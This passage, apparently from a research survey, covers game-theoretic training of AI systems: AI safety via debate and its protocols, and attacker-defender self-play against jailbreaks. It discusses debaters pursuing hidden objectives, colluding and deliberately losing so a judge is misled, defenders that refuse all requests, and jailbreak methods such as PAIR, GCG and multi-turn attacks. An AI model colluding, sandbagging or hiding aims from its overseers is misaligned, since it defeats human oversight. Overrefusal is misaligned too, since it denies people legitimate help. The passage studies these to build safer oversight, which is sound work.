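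The theorem has important limits. Its game depends on exact numerical coincidences in the payoffs, which almost all games lack. It also doesn't cover rules that use chance, and players who jump at random will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long. A version for approximate equilibria covers a wider set of games, but it assumes that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The obstacle can't arise between two strictly opposed players with finitely many options, because the equilibria of such a game form a convex set, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues note, and a convex set has no hole. The theorem is therefore a warning mainly about components that are partly opposed.

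For games without the coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe a convergent rule in which the players pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But the players need to know where the equilibrium is, and finding one is a standard hard computational problem. The problems no harder than this one form a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that there is a fast general method for finding an equilibrium.

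Even strictly opposed networks run into the same difficulty, because their payoffs aren't linear in their weights. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, showed that finding even a local solution, where neither side can gain by a small change, can be as hard as any problem in PPAD. Their proof needed linked constraints, under which one side's choice limits the other's options. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that, with such constraints, the problem can be hard even for payoffs as simple as *xy*. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) then proved hardness without linked constraints, for the case where each variable just has its own fixed range, as when a developer caps the size of every weight. These results concern the worst case, and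 a particular pair of networks may be much easier to solve.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, suspect that computational complexity is the real barrier to learning equilibria. They conjecture that if some learning rule converged in every game and each of its steps were quick to compute, Nash equilibria could also be found quickly. The conjecture is open, but they proved that if such a rule also had a quickly computable score that fell as the rule ran, finding a Nash equilibrium would be no harder than finding a resting point of gradient descent on one function. Most researchers think it is harder. So even if a rule led every game to equilibrium, there would probably be no general and practical way to calculate the single objective that the players were jointly pursuing.

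### Long-run behaviour as the meaning of a game

In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that game theorists should stop treating equilibrium as the outcome learning is supposed to reach. They propose that a game's outcomes are the states players keep returning to, even after being "jolted" a little.

In a coordination game, two players win if they make matching choices. It is an equilibrium for both to pick the first option, or for both to pick the second. A third equilibrium has both players tossing a coin, but any small lean grows until they settle on one option, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras don't count it as an outcome. In matching pennies, the idealised learners circle through all kinds of states without reaching the 50:50 equilibrium, and Papadimitriou and Piliouras count every state as an outcome.

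Larger games can behave chaotically, so the proposal needs a looser definition of returning to a state. A state is chain recurrent if players can get back to it by following the learning rule with occasional jumps, however small the jumps have to be. Charles Conley proved that every such system has a score that falls until the system reaches its chain recurrent states. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore remark that if these states are treated as a game's outcomes, every game is a potential game.

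This score may be uninformative when treated as a contest's single objective. In the idealised version of matching pennies, every state is chain recurrent, so the score is the same everywhere and, like the sum of the payoffs in a zero-sum game, predicts no movement.

A simpler version of the proposal covers only definite choices, with an arrow from one combination of choices to another wherever one player would gain by switching. The outcomes are the groups of combinations that the arrows lead into but never out of. The coordination game has two such groups, one for each option. In matching pennies, the arrows run in a circle through all four combinations, so together they form a single group. These groups are quick to compute, unlike Nash equilibria.

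*α-Rank*, a method for evaluating interacting agents, also measures how often each combination of choices occurs. One of its examples is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Simulated populations of players spend half their time at each event and almost none apart. These frequencies describe the contest more fully than a list of outcomes, because two systems can visit the same states in very different proportions.

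### Four answers about an unsettled pair

When two opposed components have not settled, there are at least four possible answers to the question of what the pair's goal is. Disturbing the pair while it runs can help a developer decide between them.

The most sceptical answer is that the pair has no goal and only its components have objectives. A disturbance that the pair never corrects would be evidence for this. The idealised matching-pennies learners, like a pair circling in the *xy* game, stay on whatever loop someone pushes them to. But their averages still approach 50:50 from every loop, and the sceptic has to explain why. The sceptical answer would fit better if small pushes also changed the long-run averages and the range of states visited, in ways that no one could predict from the payoffs.

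Someone who takes the time average as the goal can point to that recovery, and also to what happens when the payoffs change. Suppose Even wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and Odd loses 3. Both players' averages then move towards one-third heads, the new equilibrium, while the play keeps circling. This resembles the energy authority's game, where the outcome changes with the state of the world although no one is aiming at that outcome.

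The average is less informative when the components are only partly opposed. In that case, vanishing regret guarantees only that the players approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by sticking to one fixed choice. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such an equilibrium in which every choice played is always worse than some alternative. The average can also be a choice that no player makes. When Ge and colleagues applied fictitious play to the *xy* game with both numbers between −10 and 10, the players chose only −10 and 10, and their choices averaged out to zero. The average describes what a system does if the developer deploys the whole mixture of past models, but it may be a poor guide to what any one of them does.

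The proposal by Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggests a third answer, that the goal is the set of states the pair keeps returning to. An observer can test this by pushing the pair out of the set and seeing whether it comes back. If moved close to 50:50, the matching-pennies learners with η = ¼ would spiral out again towards nearly definite choices, the states that a designer who wanted fair coin-tossing would like least. Returning to a set of states is also not enough to make it the goal. A generator and discriminator that make full best responses go back to alternating between cats and dogs after almost any push, yet the proportions in the data make no difference to their cycle.

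The remaining answer is that the goal comes from whoever stops training and picks a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Suppose a developer wants to keep only Even. The copy from round 8 shows heads 52 per cent of the time, which is close to Even's part of the equilibrium, although the pair was far from equilibrium at the time. An opponent who studied this copy could win only about 0.04 per round. The copy from round 32 shows heads 93 per cent of the time and would lose about 0.87 per round to such an opponent. A developer who wanted a fair coin would keep the first copy and one who wanted heads would keep the second, though both came from the same run with the same objectives.

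An observer can test this answer by changing the rule for choosing a checkpoint while leaving the training unchanged. If the released model changes to match the new rule, at least part of the goal comes from the rule. The observer can also disturb the pair during training. If the developer then picks a different round and releases much the same model, the correction comes from the developer, much as the thermostat's designers, not the thermostat, would correct for a rewired heater.

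A developer can only choose among states that training has reached. If every saved generator produces a single kind of image, none of them will match varied data, and the developer has to keep a mixture of them or change the training. The choice also depends on what the developer measures, since the checkpoint with the sharpest images may be a generator that has stopped producing images of cats.

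## Debate: whether a contest to persuade can have truth as its goal

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which debaters take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which of them gave more true, useful information. A debater is rewarded only for persuading the judge, but Irving and his colleagues expected honesty to win because they thought it was harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge can know far less than the debaters, since he or she only has to settle the last small point on which they disagree.

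### A debate as a tree of claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes changes to a large program. Suppose one debater, Alice (not the energy consumer of the same name), submits billing code for an online shop and claims it is correct. The other, Bob, says it isn't.

| Alice's claim | Bob's reply |
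|---|---|
| The code is correct. | Its rounding function is wrong. |
| The function turns 2.5 into 3, as the shop wants. | It turns 2.5 into 2. |
| It calls a library that rounds halves up, according to the documentation. | The documentation is for version 3. The shop's server runs version 2, which rounds halves to the nearest even number. |
| The server runs version 3. | It runs version 2. |

The judge looks up the version on the server. If it is version 2, Bob wins, and the judge never has to read the rest of the code.

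Each of Alice's claims rests on several others, and Bob picks one of those to dispute. If every claim rests on three others and the argument goes four levels down, there are 3⁴ = 81 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one of them. If the code is correct, all 81 are true and Bob has no false claim to dispute. If it isn't, every false claim rests on at least one other false claim, and Bob wins by picking a false one at each level.

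Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can do only quick calculations can decide any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. In the theorem, an honest debater wins whatever the opponent does, so no equilibrium can contain a winning lie, because Bob would gain by refuting it. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob needs to know which of Alice's supporting claims is false. The judge also has to answer the last question correctly.

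### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of the protocol with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They had no fix for this "obfuscated argument" problem. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post, describes it as a possible "important quantitative limitation" of debate.

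Suppose, for example, that two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both know from a fast test, called Miller–Rabin, that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. He picks one, and Alice divides that range into ten more. Getting down to a single number takes about 300 rounds, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

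A judge could settle this case by running the test. But most hard questions have no such test, so the judge sees only that Bob insists there is a flaw and can't point to it. Ruling for Alice lets false arguments of this kind win, while ruling for Bob lets a dishonest debater defeat any long, correct argument by making the same complaint.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in 2024 by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can then win. But Alice has to document how and why every piece of her code works, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive. The method also covers fewer kinds of problems.

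### Betting on where the flaw is

In prover–estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into supporting claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that claim, and in the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

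Suppose Bob's final figure is 90 per cent and Alice says that this is too high. She gains 0.9 if the claim turns out to be false and loses 0.1 if it turns out to be true. If such claims really are false one time in ten, her average gain is

0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten other claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and give each of the ten a 90 per cent chance of being true. Those probabilities are consistent with each other, and Alice can't profit by betting against any of them because she knows no more than Bob does, so her obfuscated argument doesn't help her.

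Earlier rounds work similarly, but they compare Bob's figure for a claim with the figure implied by his estimates for its supporting claims. If he gave a claim 20 per cent and his next estimates imply 95, Alice collects the difference, provided she said 20 was too low. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can lose a little while Bob lies consistently, then win back more when he is caught. She also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger on average the closer her answer is to Bob's opening estimate. If Bob is accurate, she therefore earns more on average for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

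The reply that protects Bob from obfuscation also lets him defeat some true arguments. If a correct proof has 100 steps, all of which must hold, a dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one is wrong but he doesn't know which, so each is 99 per cent likely to be right. He is completely wrong about the proof, but his probability for each step is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting him.

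Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A breakdown is ρ-stable if changing each supporting answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The proof has ρ = 100. Arguments from many pieces of evidence are much more stable. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones to reverse the majority, so ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require provability, which means that some model of Alice's kind can correctly answer every question in the breakdown.

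When both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at any leader–follower equilibrium in which she leads. With ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing that Alice is right more than 95 per cent of the time requires each condition to fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

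Alice has to find a stable breakdown and know the answers in it. Bob has to respond well to the particular Alice he faces, using more computing power than she does. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of supporting claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs a good Bob by a procedure that needs access to the true answers. Developers can't run that procedure, so they have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

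An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. If a breakdown is unstable, some true arguments lose, but a good enough Bob still beats a false one, so the protocol fails in the safer direction.

### Picking claims at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) claim a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim down as before, but she also commits to an answer for each supporting question. Bob works out how easily errors in those answers could overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too fragile, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her answers at random and the debate continues on that answer.

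Suppose Alice claims that most of nine papers support a drug, and she is wrong. How many of her answers must be false depends on how many supporters she claimed:

| Papers that Alice says support the drug | Of these, how many must be false | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | at least 5 | 1.8 | at least 5/9 |
| 6 | at least 2 | 3 | at least 1/3 |
| 5 | at least 1 | 5 | at least 1/5 |

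In general, Bob gives every supporting answer a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He looks for the weights with the smallest sum, which is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. In the middle row, he gives each of the six papers a weight of ½, for a sum of 3. If he picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of hitting an error is at least 1 divided by the sum. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the answers, but he doesn't need any idea of which answers are false.

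With a sensitivity limit of 3 and four levels, Bob follows the errors to the bottom of the tree with a probability of at least 1/3⁴, or 1 in 81. A single debate may therefore miss a lie 80 times out of 81. But an honest Alice never loses, so one loss shows that she lied, and 371 repetitions will expose a lie with 99 per cent probability. Checking a whole tree with nine claims at every branch would mean examining 6,561 claims.

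Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy in this sense. If Alice has correct answers and a robust breakdown, she wins whatever Bob does. If Bob follows the sampling rule, he almost certainly catches a false answer over enough repetitions, whatever Alice does. The result holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable than with a leader–follower guarantee, which is plausible because neither debater's best policy depends on the other's current one. The training signal may be weak, though, if a lie makes Alice lose only one debate in 81.

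Debate still cannot settle fragile arguments efficiently. In the billing example, every claim rests on three others that must all be true, so the sensitivity is 3 and Bob's weighted choice is an ordinary random guess. Repeating the debate is then no better than checking all 81 claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions, because the number of questions needed grows at least in proportion to ρ to the power of the depth. Overcoming this limit with known techniques would require something like reading the code behind human judgment, which they consider implausible.

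The theorem also leaves no room for error by the judge, because it defines the truth of the bottom claims as whatever the judge answers. If a real judge made independent mistakes on 1 per cent of them, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 371 debates with a probability of about 98 per cent, and she would be found to be lying under the rule that one loss exposes a lie. A more lenient rule could still distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, given more debates. But repetition cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and a debater trained to win has a reason to look for such mistakes.

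### True verdicts, other purposes

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that even if all of this works and the verdicts are true, a debater may still be pursuing something else, because many different arguments can usually lead to a correct verdict. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict on safety but also forms a view about blame that nobody asked for.

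They give the debater two objectives. The task objective Φ is winning, and the latent objective Ψ is some other effect of the exchange. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the weight it puts on the second objective, subject to keeping its chance of winning above some acceptable level. There is room for this whenever several winning strategies differ in their other effects.

Holland and colleagues measure that room using a version of the 2024 protocol that includes cross-examination. Alice defends the result of a long calculation that involves chance. At each step she reports the probability that the next digit is 1, and random numbers supplied by both debaters then determine the digit. Bob can stop the debate if a report looks wrong, and the judge then tests that step. Alice also has a secret with two possible values, such as whether neglect was to blame. She raises every report by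 a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowers it by Δ if it is no.

Bob makes his own estimates by sampling, so he has to tolerate small differences. Even for a calculation that is not very sensitive to such errors, a Δ just below 1/2,400 keeps Alice's chance of winning within about 1.5 percentage points of the calculation's own chance of answering yes. The transcript's information about the secret grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until most of the secret has been revealed. Larger nudges reveal more per step, but Bob is more likely to catch them.

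With Δ = 0.0004, the product Δ² × steps reaches 1 only after about six million steps. The task is like telling a coin that lands heads 50.04 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 49.96 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees almost no disclosure in a debate of a few thousand steps, which makes its conclusion less alarming. However, the theorem describes one crude strategy in a setting where Alice can only adjust probabilities. A debater writing in English can choose which evidence to mention, and could probably convey the point about maintenance in a sentence or two.

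Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also object to a drift in Alice's reports over many steps. Over a window of 10,000 steps, this catches nudges of about 1/15,000 in the same example, and an Alice who makes them wins at most 1 debate in 150. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the defence applies only to nudges in a consistent direction. If Alice raised some reports and lowered others, in an order that depended on the secret, the drift would average out to zero.

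One can object that disclosure isn't the same as manipulation. Any honest report on a damaged bridge reveals something about the cause, and the measure counts information in the transcript whether or not the judge notices it. This objection seems right, so the theorem doesn't identify harmful debaters. Still, the debaters could have many different aims even if every verdict is true.

### Does skill at winning help the judge?

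Whether real debates lead to truth is partly an empirical question, which researchers can study by measuring how often the debater with the true answer wins. If developers make both debaters more persuasive and this share rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the contest favours truth, but if it falls to 60 per cent, the training has made the verdicts less accurate. Overall win rates don't show this, because two equally matched debaters each win about half the time however good they are.

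Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. If experimenters assign the consultant a false answer half the time and the consultant is perfectly persuasive, the judge will be right only half the time. So the judge's accuracy should fall as consultants improve, while in a debate it could rise or fall as debaters improve.

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else, and its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This showed that a contest can pick out useful evidence, though the debaters had no way to misstate the pixels they revealed.

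Later studies used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for consultancy. Judges' accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy with human debaters than with the less skilled AI debaters of the time, as one would hope.

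In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the skill of language models as debaters, for example by having a model draft several arguments and keep the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With debate, model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help.

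Training a model to win debates gives it more opportunity to discover a judge's weaknesses than selecting good arguments does. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again on reading comprehension. It raised the accuracy of a model judge by about four percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same kind of judge showed no such benefit. This is the most direct evidence of the four that optimising for victory can help a judge reach the truth, but the effect is small and the debaters were weak by current standards.

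The results are less clear outside reading comprehension. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images as well as reading comprehension. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when consultants argued for assigned answers. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed otherwise. Stronger debaters raised accuracy, but by less than in earlier studies.

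This fits the theory fairly well. A debater with access to a story can settle a dispute by quoting it, which gives the judge something easy to check at the bottom of the tree. A quotation gives no such help to a judge who can't follow a long piece of reasoning. None of these experiments tested Barnes and Christiano's worry much, because a false claim about a short story leaves little room to hide an error.

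Developers have since used a method related to debate in large-scale training. Li and colleagues point to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), in which one model criticises a mathematical proof and another checks that criticism, because a model rewarded for finding faults may invent them. But better proofs don't show whether a weaker judge benefits when both debaters get better at winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still treat training language models with the main features of their protocol as an open empirical problem.

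### Debaters who stop opposing each other

Every guarantee so far assumes that Bob wants to beat Alice. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if the debaters colluded, they could form a collective agent with an objective other than truthful argument, and the guarantees could fail. They offer this as a possible application of their framework but haven't tested it.

In a strictly zero-sum debate the two have nothing to gain from colluding. That changes if they share a latent objective of the kind that Holland and colleagues describe, which is conceivable when both are copies of one model. Their payoffs become

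Φ + λΨ for Alice and −Φ + λΨ for Bob

These add up to 2λΨ, so the pair now has something to pursue together.

How much the debaters must care about a shared objective to collude depends on how much they lose by colluding. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and Bob values the shared objective at λ. If Alice makes a false argument that serves the objective, Bob gets −1 + λ by staying silent and 1 by exposing her. He stays silent only if λ is greater than 2, which means he cares more about the shared objective than about the difference between winning and losing. But if Alice's steering doesn't affect the verdict, as with the remarks about bridge maintenance, Bob gains nothing by objecting, and any positive λ is enough to keep him quiet. Debate is therefore probably a much better defence against collusion over the verdict than against collusion over the rest of the transcript.

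Collusion would be hard to see in the scores. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, but this relies on Bob trying to keep that payoff down. If he loses on purpose, her payoff can be high even though her answers are false. A better check is to bring in a separately trained opponent and see whether it defeats arguments that Bob did not. If it does, Bob may have been weak rather than colluding, so the developer should also show him the arguments outside a debate. If he finds flaws there that he consistently ignores when facing Alice, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

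Jørgensen and colleagues propose their result about components with fixed policies as a simple way to rule out collective agency. The result gives little reassurance about debate, because two debaters that learned to collude before the developer froze their weights would meet its condition and still mislead the judge together.

### What the debaters, the judge and the whole aim at

Although a debater's objective is to win, training could make it habitually honest. A developer could test for this, as with the actor told that its grader had broken, by telling the debater that a new judge always favours a particular false answer. A debater that wants to win will defend that answer, while an honest one will tell the truth and lose. The developer couldn't predict the result even from a guarantee that honesty is the dominant strategy, because that guarantee covers only which behaviour wins under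 the original judge.

The judge's aim depends on what kind of judge it is. A person may want the truth, while a reward model gives high scores to arguments similar to ones that people rated highly, and a fixed rule applies whatever criteria its author chose. Debate can help a judge understand questions far too large to handle alone, but it has no independent way to correct the judge's beliefs about smaller questions.

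The natural test for the whole system is to change a fact and hold the debate again. If the shop upgrades its server to version 3, the verdict should switch from Bob to Alice, even though both debaters still want only to win and the judge applies the same standard. A system that passes this test on many questions tracks the truth much as the energy authority's table tracked the state of the world. The system fails the test when arguments are obfuscated, because the debate looks the same to the judge whether or not there is an error somewhere in Alice's ten ranges, so the verdict can't depend on it.

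The evidence supports, at most, a goal somewhat narrower than truth. A working debate aims at the answer its judge would reach, mistakes included, by following the whole argument down to claims simple enough to check, and it does so only where there are few places for an error to go unnoticed. It also has this goal only while Bob is able and willing to attack Alice's argument. If Bob stops trying, the verdicts can stop following the facts even though the rules, the judge and Alice's objective stay the same.

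## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Unlike a debate, which is useful for its verdict, attacker–defender training is useful for one of its components, a defender that stays safe whatever anyone types. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a zero-sum game. A reward model gives each of the defender's replies to the attacker a score from −1 to 1. The defender learns to raise the score and the attacker learns to lower it. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal 0, and a safe and helpful reply more than 0.

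### Why a defender at equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues prove that at any Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. Suppose the pair is at an equilibrium, but some prompt draws an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time and make the score −1. A player at equilibrium can't gain by switching, so the score must already be −1. But then the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair wasn't at an equilibrium.

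The proof requires a reply that is always safe, such as a refusal. The reward model also has to be right, because "safe" in the theorem only means that the reward model scores the reply at least 0. The attacker has to be free to send any prompt, or it couldn't exploit a prompt that gets an unsafe reply. The attacker and defender also have to reach the equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

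A less obvious assumption is that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Language models usually pick their replies at random from a range of possibilities, and this leaves a gap. Take a game with two prompts. One is openly harmful, so nothing scores better than a refusal. The other is an ordinary question about cleaning products, and a safe and useful answer to it scores 0.5. Suppose the defender always refuses the harmful request, but answers the question usefully two times in three and dangerously one time in three. Its average score on the question is

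⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 1 = 0

If the attacker only sends the harmful request, the score is 0, and switching to the question wouldn't lower it. The defender can't gain by changing its behavior either, because the attacker never asks the question. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender is unsafe on one of the prompts a third of the time.

### A defender that refuses everything

A defender that refuses every request satisfies the theorem's conclusion. In the two-prompt game, this defender is also part of an equilibrium, since refusing is the best reply to an attacker that sends only the harmful request. Real training can produce a similar defender. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The defence nearly eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless test questions that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4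 per cent.

The reward that Liu and colleagues use in practice is therefore more detailed than the one in the theorem. A classifier labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, and each reply as harmful or not and as a refusal or not. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for whether it refused when it should have. If both amounts are 1, its scores are:

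| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite of each score the defender gets, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. It rewrites a given request, which is harmful half the time, and earns a bonus if the new version keeps the original's label as harmful or harmless. A defender that refuses everything averages 1 on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, while one that tells them apart averages 2.

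If the labels are correct, this reward also closes the gap left by random replies. The best available score on every prompt is 2, so the defender must average 2 at equilibrium. If it averaged less on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The defender therefore has to give the best reply to every prompt every time. Before equilibrium, the incentives are weaker because a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores no worse than a refusal.

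The bonuses for keeping the label and for following the required format aren't part of the zero-sum payoff. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft versions of rules about which strategies are allowed. The theorem would apply exactly if the rules were absolute, and it applies approximately if the bonuses are large enough.

### Requiring the best reply to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap by switching to subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If a refusal scoring at least 0 is always available, an unsafe reply is never the best one, so the defender never gives it. In the two-prompt game, this rules out the occasional dangerous answer. It also rules out a defender that refuses everything, because a useful answer to the question about cleaning products scores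 more than a refusal.

This strengthens the claim that the defender is safe but weakens the case for crediting safety to the pair. The defender's best reply to a given prompt depends on the prompt and the judge, not on how often the attacker sends it, so the ideal defender can be described without mentioning an attacker. The attacker matters because a neural network can't learn a separate reply to each of countless prompts. The defender learns from the prompts the attacker chooses, and changing its reply to one changes its replies to others.

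As in other leader–follower games, the pair's single objective depends on which component leads. If the attacker learns quickly and the defender slowly, the defender leads and in effect raises its score on the worst prompt the attacker can find, which is close to what developers mean by robustness. In Wen and colleagues' formal account, the attacker leads, so the pair would be searching for prompts on which even the best reply scores badly. The final score would be the same in both cases if the defender had a separate best reply to every prompt, but real networks have no such guarantee. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute their equilibrium exactly, so they approximate it by freezing each component in turn while the other learns.

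### An attacker with nothing to gain from gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the game between attacker and defender shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. An attacker that learns to do this stops looking for real weaknesses.

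Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker if the original request is harmful and the defender complies, or if the request is harmless and the defender declines. Gibberish now helps neither side, so the components are only partly opposed. The attacker's objective is also closer to what the developer wants to learn about.

The drawback is that the zero-sum proof no longer applies. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each component can set its probabilities separately for every input, but they don't prove that the defender is safe at that equilibrium. It can't be perfectly safe, because training penalizes each component for moving away from a reference model, to keep its text readable. With their penalty weight of 0.1, if one reply's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities at equilibrium is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000,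 times what it was in the reference model. So if the reference model was equally likely to give a safe reply and a harmful one whose reward is 1 lower, the defender would still give the harmful one about once in 22,000 tries. Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also train with a penalty of this kind, though their theorems leave it out.

At AdvGame's intended equilibrium, the defender is rarely unsafe, and the evidence that the pair aims at safety has to come from experiments.

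### How robust the defenders became

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards and harmless requests that resemble them. The middle columns show how often the model replied harmfully to the disguised requests. Self-RedTeam is Liu and colleagues' method.

| Tests reported by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC or AdvGame | Harmless requests answered, before and after the group's own method |
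|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – | 99.2%, 97.9% |
| Wen and colleagues (MAGIC) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 99.2%, 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues (AdvGame) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 100%, 94.4% |

The groups used different models to judge harm, which is probably why the original model's figures differ, so the fair comparisons are within rows. Each later method is much more robust than Self-RedTeam but answers slightly fewer harmless requests. The drop can be larger. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9 per cent of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original model, although it did better than the original on another test of harmless questions.

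None of these defenders is safe on every prompt. During training, Self-RedTeam's defender lost often at first and then avoided harm in nearly 100 per cent of its games. But when Liu and colleagues tested the trained 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly revises a prompt to find one that works, still succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time, down from 21.8 per cent before training. An attack spread over several turns of conversation, which the training game didn't include, succeeded against 66 per cent of the test cases, down from 76. A defender may beat its training partner only because the partner has stopped finding new attacks.

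The same caution applies to MAGIC. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training against each other. The attackers improved early on, the defenders caught up, and later attackers struggled to find better attacks. They interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium. But the multi-turn attack still succeeded against the final 7-billion-parameter defender in 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with 94.9 per cent for the original model.

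The kinds of attack used in training also affect what the defender learns to resist. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text. Paulus and colleagues found that AdvGame training cut the success rate of PAIR, which also writes readable attacks, from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent against the Qwen model. With Self-RedTeam, the rate was 37.2 per cent. Against GCG, which produces unreadable strings, AdvGame's defender failed 25.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than Self-RedTeam's 23.4 per cent.

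### Whether the contest itself helped

Liu and colleagues found that training against an attacker that also learns made a defender more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the disguised requests in WildJailbreak succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time originally, 50.5 per cent after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2 per cent after training against the learning attacker. The defender trained on fixed attacks had reached nearly perfect training scores very quickly, so it had apparently learned those attacks and little else.

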